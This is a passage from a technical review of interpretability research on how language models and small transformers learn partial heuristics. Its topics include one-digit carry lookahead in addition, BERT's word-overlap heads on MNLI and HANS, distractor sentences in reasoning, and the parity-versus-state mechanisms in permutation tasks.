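Baeumel and colleagues tested the rule on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models from 2023 and 2024 that write one digit per token. They first trained probes on each model's activations just before it writes the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum. The probes read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. The models had apparently not computed the units digit by then, but their activations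 might still have encoded whether the units produce a carry, which takes less information than the digit itself.

A more direct test used five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different carry pattern. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right.

| Carry pattern | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not sum to 9 | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
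| Units carry, tens do not pass it on | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens carry by themselves | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens sum to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens sum to 9, units do not carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The errors fall almost entirely on the two patterns that the rule does not settle, but both models still do better than chance on them. A model that ignored the units, for example by always or never assuming a carry, could not tell these two patterns apart. Any accuracy it gained on one it would lose on the other, so its average over both would be 50%. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so both models must get some information from the units, though too little to predict the carry reliably.

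### Checking the predicted averages

The rule also predicts average accuracy. Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and only a sum of 9 leaves the carry undetermined. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predict that the first digit will be right (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4% of the time. Mistral scored 94.6% and Gemma scored 97.1%. With one solved example in the prompt, they scored 97.5% and 98.0%.

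The match is less impressive than it looks because the calculation treats all 19 possible sums as equally likely. Only one of the 100 possible pairs of digits sums to 0, while ten sum to 9. With uniformly random digits, the carry is undetermined 10% of the time, and the rule predicts 95% accuracy. Three of the four measured scores are two or three points higher, as we would expect if the models beat chance on the undetermined cases.

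The correction is also simple for longer sums. With random digits, a column sum is equally likely to end in any of the ten digits, and c_max of those endings leave the carry undetermined. The predicted accuracy is therefore 1 − c_max/20.

| Numbers added | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% |
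| 10 | 55.5% | 55% |

Baeumel and colleagues tested sums of two to eleven numbers. With one solved example in the prompt, both models' accuracy on the first digit declined roughly as the rule predicted, though it was somewhat lower than predicted on the longest sums. A shift of two or three points hardly affects that comparison.

A bigger problem is that the predicted decline comes more from choosing between possible carries at random than from looking only one digit ahead. Suppose the tens digits of four numbers sum to 27. The rule treats the carry as undecided, because an incoming carry of 3 would bring the total to 30. But the units would have to sum to at least 30, which happens only about 2% of the time. A model that saw just one column ahead and always chose the likelier carry would get the first digit right about 95% of the time with four numbers and more than 90% with ten. The steep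 decline therefore means that the models guess badly or that something else also goes wrong, such as adding up a long column. The five carry patterns are stronger evidence for the rule than any of the averages, because they show errors on the sums where the rule predicts them.

### When one token holds three digits

Llama-3-8B correctly answered at least 99% of the sums in each of the five sets. Its tokens hold up to three digits, so it writes an answer such as 402 in one step and works out all three digits together. To recreate the difficulty of predicting a carry, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers, whose sum takes two tokens. Before writing the first token, the model needs the carry from the hundreds column, whose digit is in the second token.

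Llama-3 did well when the hundreds digits produced the carry by themselves, as in 111,721 + 111,435. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when the carry came from the tens and passed through hundreds digits that sum to 9, as in 111,382 + 111,634. So the model seems to predict the carry from only the first digit of each number's next token. The test had no sums in which the hundreds digits sum to 9 and no carry arrives from the tens, so the drop could also reflect a tendency to predict no carry.

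For this explanation to work, Llama-3 must be able to pick out the 3 in 382, although 382 is a single token. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that it can. They trained a separate probe for each digit position, with the digits 0 to 9 placed around a circle. On numbers not used in training, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes that placed the whole number on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

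Levy and Geva also moved one digit halfway round its circle while Llama processed a prompt such as "375 + 0 =". If the model relied only on this representation, moving the tens digit this way should make it answer 325. The model gave the exact intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. These circular representations therefore influence the answer, but the model probably also has other information about the number.

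The computation is partly separate for each digit too. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to the units, tens or hundreds. When they replaced the units group's activations in 347 + 231 with those from 261 + 512, the answer could change from 578 to 573. Such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

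They then transferred units digits that should produce a carry, such as the 7 + 5 from 347 + 415. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582, so the transfer changed the last digit without adding the carry. Other parts of the model must supply the carry. In Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, they looked for neurons active while the model was writing the hundreds digit. They found many for the hundreds digit, a smaller group for the tens digit that was active in only a few layers, and none for the units digit. This fits a lookahead of one digit. However, the sums used to find the neurons contained no carries, so the search could have missed neurons that respond to the units digits only when a carry depends on them.

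### A noisy estimate in place of a coin flip

Wen and colleagues offer an account that explains why a model might beat chance on the hard sums. They studied Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, and propose that it estimates a continuous quantity,

Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …

where t₁ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, t₂ that of the column after it, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly off, the carry will be wrong whenever the error crosses a whole number.

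For 147 + 293, Φ is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, which is safely between 1 and 2. For 147 + 255 it is 1.02, and for the sum of four numbers above it is 3.01, so a small error is enough to lose the carry. Both accounts predict that these last two sums are hard, but their predictions differ for other sums. Under the one-digit rule, 145 + 255 and 149 + 259 are equally hard, because the tens digits sum to 9 in both. Under the noisy estimate, the first is harder, because its Φ is 1.00 and the second's is 1.08. A model using a noisy estimate would also be right more than half the time whether or not the units carry, as Mistral and Gemma were.

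The evidence comes mainly from the last layer of Qwen3-4B, where activations for columns with the same digit sum lie along a path ordered by Φ. Wrong answers cluster where the path crosses from one output digit to the next. The output digit is already nearly determined at that layer, so the evidence shows more about the estimate than about how the model computes it.

Bie and colleagues found that commercial models of 2025 also made carrying errors near these thresholds. They counted an error as a "close carry" if the model carried from a column totalling 9 or failed to carry from one totalling 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors on long sums were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the numbers.

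These totals include any incoming carry, so the category covers more than the cases where the one-digit rule can fail. Digits that sum to 8 can total 9 after an incoming carry but never produce a carry, while digits that sum to 10 always produce one. The rule gets both cases right, whereas a noisy estimate could fail on either. Counting these cases separately would test the two accounts against each other, but Bie and colleagues group them together.

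Baeumel and colleagues tested the rule in small models that are two to three years old, so their results don't establish whether larger models predict carries from more than one digit ahead. The later results show that carries near a threshold still caused errors in 2025, but they don't show that newer models use the same rule.

### Small models that learn to carry

Researchers can describe the procedure more completely in transformers trained only on arithmetic. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, analysed a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers from left to right. For a digit in the middle of the answer, three attention heads each handle one column. One supplies the last digit of the current column's sum. Another determines whether the next column to the right produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither. The third checks whether the column after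 that produces a carry. This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorised the right digit for each, although they did not prove it.

So the model looks two columns ahead. It can add 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column that sums to 9, but it is unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it. The failure has little effect on average accuracy because, with random digits, a carry reaches a given column through two columns that sum to 9 only about once in 200 sums.

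In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) fixed the errors caused by predicting carries from only one digit ahead. Adding attention heads to a single layer had not helped, and adding hard examples had only made training faster. The smallest design that clearly reduced the errors had two layers with three heads each. They trained 46 models, almost all with two or more layers, and adjusted 60% of the training data to include rare cases more often, for instance by making digits sum to 9. Of these models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

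From the accurate models they worked out an exact procedure. Each column gets the value 0 if its digits sum to 8 or less, 1 if they sum to 10 or more, and U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9. The units column can't receive a carry, so a 9 there counts as 0. The model then combines the value X of one column with the value Y of the column to its right:

combine(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, which gives U, and the units digits sum to 12, which gives 1. The carry into the hundreds is therefore 1, and the first digit of the answer is 4. In 445 + 555, the tens and hundreds both give U, and the carry from the units makes both of them 1.

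For two numbers, U marks exactly the case where the one-digit rule leaves two candidates. Both methods narrow the candidates in the same way, but Mistral and Gemma lack the combining operation that completes the calculation. This operation gives the same result however the columns are grouped, so a model could in principle compute it with an associative scan like the one for shuffled objects. Quirke and colleagues instead describe their models as resolving the uncertainty from left to right over several tokens.

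An automated search found all the required parts in each of the 27 accurate models that can add, though different models used different heads for them. When the researchers used activation patching in four models to change only the carry that decides a digit, exactly the answer digits that it affects changed. In a five-digit model, they kept the 48 components they had identified and replaced the other 104 with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead. The researchers could not show that any single head picks out the column that decides the carry, and they do not claim that large language models work this way.

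Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division of labour in two-layer models that add three-digit numbers. The first layer separates columns that sum to 10 or more from the rest and treats a sum of 9 as a special case. A head in the second layer helps determine where a carry is needed, and the final MLP adds it. Without that MLP, digits that needed no carry were still right at least 89% of the time, while those that needed one were usually one too low. Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence of this in three 7-billion-parameter language models.

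The way a problem is written can determine whether a model learns to carry. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps, a task in which carries can be as large as 30. The best of three models trained with a space between digits got 89% of products exactly right, while the only model trained without spaces got 1%.

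In the successful model, activations at the space before each digit form a ring, and the position on the ring corresponds to the incoming carry. Replacing the activation at one of these spaces with one from a problem with a different carry changed the next digit to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces help by giving the model a place to work out the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. They have not yet ruled out other explanations, such as the extra computation that additional tokens allow.

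## Language tasks: word-matching features that general behaviour depends on

In the arithmetic models, each partial rule favours some answers over others. The word-matching heads in BERT affect the answer less directly, because a more general computation builds on their output. Bhaskar and colleagues studied these heads on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

### The word-overlap shortcut

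In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Each pair in MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, is labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. When two sentences share most of their words, the label is often "entailment", so a model can do well just by matching words. *SesameBERT* (2019) notes that counterexamples are probably too rare in MNLI to stop a model from learning this shortcut.

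*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test built around such counterexamples. For instance, "The doctor advised the president" does not entail "The president advised the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. Half of the pairs in HANS are labelled entailment and half non-entailment. According to *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser* (2019), four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, scored about 50% on HANS overall and close to 0% on the non-entailment pairs, so they must have answered "entailment" almost every time.

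Bhaskar and colleagues trained BERT for five passes over MNLI and found that longer training helped with some counterexamples. Its MNLI accuracy levelled off early, but its accuracy on some kinds of non-entailment pair started to rise much later. It eventually classified 86.7% of pairs correctly when the two sentences swapped roles, such as those of the doctor and the president. It reached only 33.0% on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", and it never improved on several other kinds. "General behaviour" here means handling some of the counterexamples, and BERT remains far from having a general algorithm for entailment.

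### Pruning BERT down to subnetworks

Bhaskar and colleagues then removed parts of the trained model to find smaller sets of components, or subnetworks, that still do the task. They gave each of BERT's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers a switch that could take any value between 0 and 1. They kept BERT's weights fixed and adjusted the switches to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushed the share of removed components, called the sparsity, towards a target. They then rounded each switch to on or off and replaced each removed component's output with its average. They ran this search 12 times for each target, with different random seeds. No run removed an MLP layer, so the subnetworks differ only in their attention heads.

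At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about three percentage points of the full model's 83.3% on MNLI. On the "if" pairs, however, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetwork that scored 50.2% beat the full model on those pairs but got only 19.5% of the swapped-role pairs right. Another got 41.4% of the swapped-role pairs right and 18.0% of the "if" pairs. Different subnetworks had thus kept different parts of the general behaviour, and MNLI accuracy gave no hint of which. (Whole models trained with different seeds vary in a similar way.)

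At 70% sparsity, accuracy on MNLI was still 74% to 76%, but nearly all the subnetworks failed on almost every kind of counterexample. The general behaviour weakened gradually as the researchers removed more heads. They found no subnetwork above 30% sparsity that generalised as well as the full model.

Nine attention heads, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the heuristic core, appeared in every subnetwork at both levels. If the search had picked heads at random, even the 12 sparsest subnetworks would almost certainly have had none in common. Four of the nine mostly link words that occur in both sentences, such as the two mentions of "doctor". Other heads in the early layers attend to the previous or next word, and those in later layers often attend to the marker that separates the sentences.

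They found a similar core when they trained BERT to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Word matching fails on pairs such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?". Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork for this task, and five of them also belong to the core for entailment. BERT may therefore have learned to match words during its original training on general text, but the researchers did not test this.

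### Rival subnetworks or a shared core

Grokking occurs when a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, then suddenly succeeds on new ones after much more training. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, explain it as a competition between two largely separate subnetworks. A large one fits the training data and dominates at first, and a small one that generalises takes over later.

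They studied a small network with 1,000 neurons in one hidden layer. Each input was a list of 40 values, all either 1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of three of them:

y = x_i · x_j · x_k

The network had to learn which three positions mattered. The product is −1 if an odd number of the three values are −1, so this is another parity task. Early in training, nearly the whole network was needed to reproduce its predictions. When it began to generalise, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. The weights of those neurons had grown rapidly just before the change, while those of most other neurons shrank towards zero.

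Even the early subnetwork may do more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues also trained a transformer on addition and found that it beat chance on new sums well before it generalised fully. Its accuracy at that stage matched the share of test sums it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a sum from training. It seems to have combined memory with the rule that a + b equals b + a, which is itself a partial heuristic.

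BERT's late improvement on HANS resembles grokking, so Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether competition between subnetworks could explain it. If so, subnetworks that generalise should share few components with those that do not. But all the subnetworks shared the same nine attention heads, including those the researchers extracted from BERT just before it began to generalise.

Under the rival-subnetworks account, a model's effective size should also fall as it generalises. Effective size is the size of the smallest subnetwork that performs about as well as the full model (within three percentage points, in Bhaskar and colleagues' work). They measured it at successive stages of training. On MNLI it stayed roughly constant, but on the HANS counterexamples it rose steeply as BERT's accuracy on them improved.

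Part of this rise is expected, because any small subnetwork that relies on word overlap matches the full model as long as the full model gets almost every counterexample wrong. But if BERT had then switched to a compact general solution, a small subnetwork should also have matched the improved model, and pruning found none that did. The evidence therefore favours the other explanation, that BERT first learns shallow features and later adds heads that build on them.

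The two results are compatible because the networks and tasks are so different. For the product of three values, a few neurons can hold the complete solution, and nothing in a memorised list of examples helps to compute it. For entailment, knowing which words match helps both the shortcut and a better method. To detect that the doctor and the president have swapped roles, a model has to match each word to its other mention before it can compare what the two people do.

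### Removing the core heads

Bhaskar and colleagues removed each of the nine heads from the full model to test whether the general behaviour depends on the shortcut's features. Shared heads alone would not prove that it does, since pruning keeps any head that helps on MNLI. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of these ablations. The last column covers sentence pairs such as "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" and "The tourists shouted".

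| Removed | MNLI | Swapped roles | "If" clause | "Believed that" clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| These three together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 37.6 | 34.1 |

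Removing head 0 in layer 4 hardly changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI but almost halved it on the swapped-role pairs. With three heads removed together, BERT got 96.4% of those pairs wrong. This is the strongest evidence that the general behaviour depends on the core, because a separate general subnetwork should have kept working after these removals.

Deleting the components behind a shortcut mostly makes BERT less robust, because it also removes information that the better method needs. An exception is head 11 in layer 8, whose removal slightly improved accuracy on all the counterexamples in the table but lowered the MNLI score by 2.3 points. The heads in the core therefore differ, and some may favour the shortcut.

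Bhaskar and colleagues describe the effects of removing several heads as more than additive, which suggests that the heads can partly substitute for one another. On the swapped-role pairs, removing the three heads one at a time caused losses of 16.4, 18.1 and 41.3 points, or 75.8 in total, and removing them together caused a loss of 83.1. On the "if" and "believed that" pairs, however, the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

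The ablations also give a reason to question the name "heuristic core". Without the three heads, BERT labelled nearly every swapped-role pair "entailment", as the shortcut would. So the shortcut's answer does not depend on these heads, and may come from other components or be the model's default. The heads compute shallow features, but in the full model they seem to matter more for overriding the shortcut than for producing its answer.

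RoBERTa, a similar model that generalises better, gave comparable results. Its subnetworks shared 11 heads, and removing one of these lowered accuracy on counterexamples with an added phrase such as "by the manager" from 93.2% to 73.9%. GPT-2's results were less clear. Removing some of its shared heads lowered accuracy on the "if" pairs from 47.4% to about 35%, but removing another raised it to 57.6%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may also have learned shortcuts for answering "contradiction". They warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters might generalise differently.

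### Shortcuts in a chain of written steps

BERT has to combine its shallow features within a single pass, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use a shortcut at one step and a better method at another. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, using short arithmetic stories. In one, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter.

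To find how many apples Judy has, a model needs Peggy's 5, Walter's 7 and Judy's 9, in that order. The sentence about Judy's mother is irrelevant, but it contains the name in the question, so a model that picks sentences by word overlap will tend to pick it.

Aoki and colleagues first tested whether models are misled in this way. They added one irrelevant sentence to each of 76 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and to a set of artificial problems like the one above. The table shows how often four models used the added sentence in their reasoning, depending on whether it was about an unrelated person or someone like "Judy's mother".

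| Model | GSM8K, unrelated | GSM8K, overlapping | Artificial, unrelated | Artificial, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 18.4% | 57.9% | 10.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.2% | 69.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5% | 67.1% | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4 | 21.1% | 35.5% | 0% | about 0% |

Overlap made a large difference in most cases, though not for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on the artificial problems. Using the irrelevant sentence often only added unnecessary steps. GPT-4's accuracy on the GSM8K problems fell only from 85.5% to 84.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 81.6% to 64.5%.

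Aoki and colleagues also moved the irrelevant sentence closer to the start of the problem. On GSM8K, this affected only one extra problem out of 76 for each of three models. On the artificial problems, however, GPT-3.5 used the sentence 49% of the time, up from 21%.

Their main experiment tested when the shortcuts have most influence. They wrote 300 artificial problems of five steps for each shortcut, with a tempting wrong sentence for each of the three middle steps. After "Peggy has 5 apples", for example, the sentences about Walter and about Judy's mother both continue from Peggy, but only Walter's leads to Judy. The researchers supplied the correct reasoning up to a given step and recorded which sentence the model used next. They then calculated

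r = N_wrong / (N_wrong + N_right)

where N_wrong and N_right count how often the model chose the tempting sentence and the correct one. A model choosing between them at random would have an r of 0.5.

The models chose the tempting sentence more often at steps further from the answer. At most steps r was above 0.5, so relying on the shortcut was worse than choosing at random. The fall in r as the models approached the answer was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. In a follow-up test with many more irrelevant sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still favoured the tempting ones. They again made fewer errors towards the end, except for GPT-3.5 with overlapping names.

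Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models can plan only a few steps ahead, so they pick the sentence that leads to the answer when it is a few steps away and use shortcuts otherwise. This explanation is plausible, but all the problems in the main experiment had five steps, so a model closer to the answer had also seen more correct steps. Those steps may have served as examples of which sentences to choose. Comparing problems of different lengths would separate the two effects. The researchers also studied only the models' output, so they could not identify a switch between two internal mechanisms.

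Pan and colleagues' survey summarises one case in which a model does combine a heuristic with a general algorithm internally. A small transformer trained to find paths through trees works backwards from the goal, climbing one level per layer. When the path is too long for its layers, it falls back on a heuristic that looks only one step ahead. In Aoki and colleagues' account, too, the model uses a heuristic when its general method cannot reach far enough.

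### Later tests on reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have trained models specifically to reason at length before answering. In *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025) gave four models similar story problems with several irrelevant chains of facts. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest, got 97.6% of these right and 98.6% of equally long problems in which every fact was relevant. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, got 50.1% right with the irrelevant facts and 65.4% without them. The researchers limited each model to 4,000 tokens, which may have cut short some of QwQ-32B's answers.

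Detailed analysis of the written steps was possible for only two smaller models, and only where the final answer was right. In Llama 3.1 8B's solutions, 60.2% of the statements were necessary when the irrelevant facts shared no names or objects with the question, compared with 34.0% when they shared both. Overlap therefore still influenced which facts this model used. The figures are for whole solutions, so they don't show whether the influence was stronger in the early steps.

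Other tests support the idea that models can look only a limited distance ahead. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and o3 on finding paths through networks. R1 and o3-mini handled problems that required more lookahead than ordinary language models could manage, but their accuracy also fell once the required lookahead grew large enough. In one test, all the models did almost perfectly if the facts appeared in the order in which they were needed, so the difficulty was in choosing the next fact rather than using it.

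Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for plans inside Qwen3-32B while it reasoned. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. A probe trained to read the final answer did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when the probe's probability for the right answer jumped to 0.94. On general knowledge questions, a probe could often read a rough guess near the start of the reasoning, but this guess was less accurate than the answer the model gave without reasoning. These results agree with Aoki and colleagues' description of a vague early signal and a late exact answer, though they concern the final answer rather than the choice of the next step.

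Early mistakes may be hard to recover from. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the first step of a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, its final accuracy was 40% lower on average. The gap remained among questions of similar difficulty, but it is only a correlation.

A quick guess can also affect when a model stops reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) forced models to answer without reasoning and compared these guesses with their reasoned answers. When DeepSeek-R1 counted letters in words, its guesses were right 55.8% of the time and its reasoned answers 99.2%. When its guess was far from its reasoned answer, its reasoning was 32% longer on average. The models often reached the right answer and then kept checking it.

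To test whether the guess causes the extra checking, Dang and colleagues deleted the question as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model reached its first answer. This shortened the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%, with little change in accuracy. Deleting the question also leaves the model with less to check against, so this result alone doesn't show that the guess is the cause. They also trained the model to make particular guesses, and found that wrong guesses lengthened its reasoning while correct ones shortened it. These models therefore don't simply rely less on a heuristic as they get closer to an answer.

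Training can also teach a model to choose better steps. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, used A\*, a search algorithm from 1968 that combines a heuristic with an exact procedure by design. It always explores next the fact c with the lowest value of

f(c) = w(c) + h(c)

where w(c) is the number of steps needed to reach c and h(c) is an estimate of how many remain. The estimate only sets the order of the search. As long as it is never too high, A\* finds a shortest proof.

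Opedal and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on written records of such searches and then rewarded it for good proofs. The share of problems for which it wrote a completely correct proof rose from about 0% to as much as 93.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without this training, reached 79.6% with worked examples in its prompt. On a second set of problems with more possible steps, the model learned better from searches that used an imperfect estimate of the remaining distance than from searches that used the exact distance. The experiment measures only the written proofs, so it is still unknown whether the trained model computes anything like h(c) internally.

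## How training decides which mechanism a model learns

The permutation models are useful for studying this question because the same model, trained on the same sequences in a different order, can learn either of two mechanisms. In some runs it learns to merge actions into complete states (AA), and in others it learns to compute parity first and find the rest of the state by merging (PAA). Li and colleagues found several ways to change the outcome, but why these methods work is much less certain.

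### Parity first, or parity and state together

Li and colleagues compared the training of two Pythia models on S₅, one AA and one PAA. Both improved by handling longer and longer sequences, rather than by getting slightly better at every length. In the AA model, parity accuracy and full-state accuracy rose together. The PAA model first got the parity right at all 100 positions, and only then got the full state right on longer and longer sequences. AA models tended to learn faster and to reach a lower final loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

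The two types diverge so early that the researchers could classify later runs after 10,000 of about 140,000 training steps, by checking how far along the sequence each model got the parity and the state right. Their counts of AA and PAA models therefore rely on this early check, not on a patching analysis of every model.

Across many runs, architecture and starting weights had the most influence on whether a model learned AA or PAA, and model size had little effect. GPT-2 models learned AA and PAA about equally often, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models usually learned AA if they were pretrained and PAA if they started from random weights. The two architectures differ in several ways, such as how they encode positions and whether attention and MLP work in sequence or in parallel, but Li and colleagues did not test which difference matters.

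### Changing the outcome with an earlier task

Li and colleagues also trained models on another task before the S₃ permutation task. In one version, the models learned to predict the next token in artificial documents of the six S₃ actions. Each document mixed four "topics" that favoured different actions, so earlier tokens gave clues about later ones. A control version used documents of random actions, in which nothing was predictable. In a third version, the models learned to output only the parity.

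| Earlier training | Models | Mechanism learned on S₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Topic documents | GPT-2 and Pythia from random weights | Always AA |
| Random documents | Control | Same proportions as without it |
| Parity | GPT-2 and Pythia from random weights | PAA |
| Parity | Pythia pretrained on text | PAA instead of the usual AA |

The control shows that extra practice with these tokens is not enough to produce AA, so the predictable structure of the topic documents must matter. A second set of topics had the same effect. Li and colleagues do not explain this effect, which is surprising because a model can identify topics by counting tokens regardless of order, and that seems closer to computing parity than to merging actions.

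The effect of parity training is easier to understand, since the model has already learned the heuristic when it starts the permutation task. Adding a loss term that rewarded an early layer for making parity readable had the same effect. The models usually generalised better when this term also required the layer to keep the original action readable. Rewarding parity alone may have removed information that the later layers needed.

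### Why the easy part comes first

Computing parity lowers the loss at every position, whereas a partly built scan lowers it only near the start of the sequence. The loss at one position, in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct state. Computing the parity lowers this loss by one bit. Computing the exact state lowers it by 2.6 bits on S₃ and 6.9 on S₅, but only at positions the scan already covers. The table compares the total reductions for a sequence of 100 actions, assuming the model spreads probability evenly over the states it has not ruled out.

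| What the model knows | Bits saved on S₃ | Bits saved on S₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Parity at all 100 positions | 100 | 100 |
| State at the first 8 positions | 21 | 55 |
| State at the first 16 positions | 41 | 111 |
| State at the first 32 positions | 83 | 221 |
| State at the first 64 positions | 165 | 442 |

On S₃, parity reduces the loss more than a scan with five rounds of merging, which covers 32 positions. This comparison is only a rough guide to which one a model learns first, because training follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, not the total reduction from a finished feature.

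By this reasoning, short sequences should favour AA. On S₃ sequences of ten actions, parity saves only 10 bits and the exact state saves 26. Li and colleagues had a similar idea and trained five GPT-2 models on sequences cut to 10 actions, then 25, then 50, then the full 100. Two learned AA and three learned PAA, about the same split as without this curriculum. Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that the size of the saving decides the mechanism.

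Parity is also the part of the answer that does not depend on the order of the actions. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) prove which properties of the final state a model can always determine just by counting how often each action occurs, for sequences of three or more actions. On S₃ and S₅, the only such property is parity. They also trained small transformers on various sets of transformations and shuffled the earlier actions in the input. Beyond the range in which the models tracked the exact state, shuffling hardly changed the predictions, so the models had apparently learned what can be determined by counting.

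Learning which positions to attend to can take much longer. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair (keeping only the remainder after division by 17). The model soon learned to copy the first number but got the sums wrong, often repeating the same output. The loss barely fell for about 100 steps while attention gradually shifted to the correct pairs, and then the loss dropped suddenly.

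To test whether attention caused the delay, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start, and the model learned faster. Reducing that attention to a half or a fifth of its value slowed learning. Giving the model its final attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that initially represent the tokens) removed the plateau, but giving it the final MLP or the embeddings without the attention weights did not.

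A scan may pose a similar problem, because attention has to find a position a certain distance back at each layer, whereas for parity it only has to pick out odd actions, wherever they are. This would help explain why PAA models learn parity first, but neither group tested this explanation.

Networks do not necessarily learn parity first. Marchetti and colleagues prove that certain two-layer networks learn to combine transformations one mathematical component at a time, in an order that depends on how the input encodes the transformations. Zhang and Li tested whether this carries over to transformers, using a task that combined S₃ with an independent three-way counter. They chose an encoding for which the components have equal scores under the theory, but their transformers learned the counter accurately and only the parity of the S₃ part. The theory's score is therefore not enough to predict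 what a transformer will learn.

### Why a partial solution may stay

Longer training does not always turn a partial solution into a complete one. Zhang and Li trained a four-layer transformer for five million steps on S₄, the 24 rearrangements of four objects. By the end, it tracked the exact state for only about nine actions. At positions 17 to 100, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, but in those cases it identified the exact state only 8.28% of the time, close to the 8.33% expected from guessing among the 12 states with the right parity.

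The correct answers in the training data still distinguish those 12 states, so Zhang and Li investigated why the model was not learning from those answers. Each example pushes the weights towards its own correct state, but the pushes from different examples point in different directions. At position 40, in nine transformers on three tasks, the combined push was only 0.8% to 3.3% as strong as it would have been had they all pointed the same way.

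This cancellation has been measured, but its role in keeping the models stuck is still a conjecture. General disturbances to the training signal did not help. Pushing the weights in a direction taken from later training improved accuracy locally but did not extend the range of exact tracking.

Other networks do move beyond partial solutions. Zhang and Li also trained LSTMs and GRUs, which update an internal state one action at a time, on the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. In all six runs with suitable learning rates, the networks first narrowed the answer to three states and guessed among them. All six then learned to track the state almost exactly, though one later lost that accuracy.

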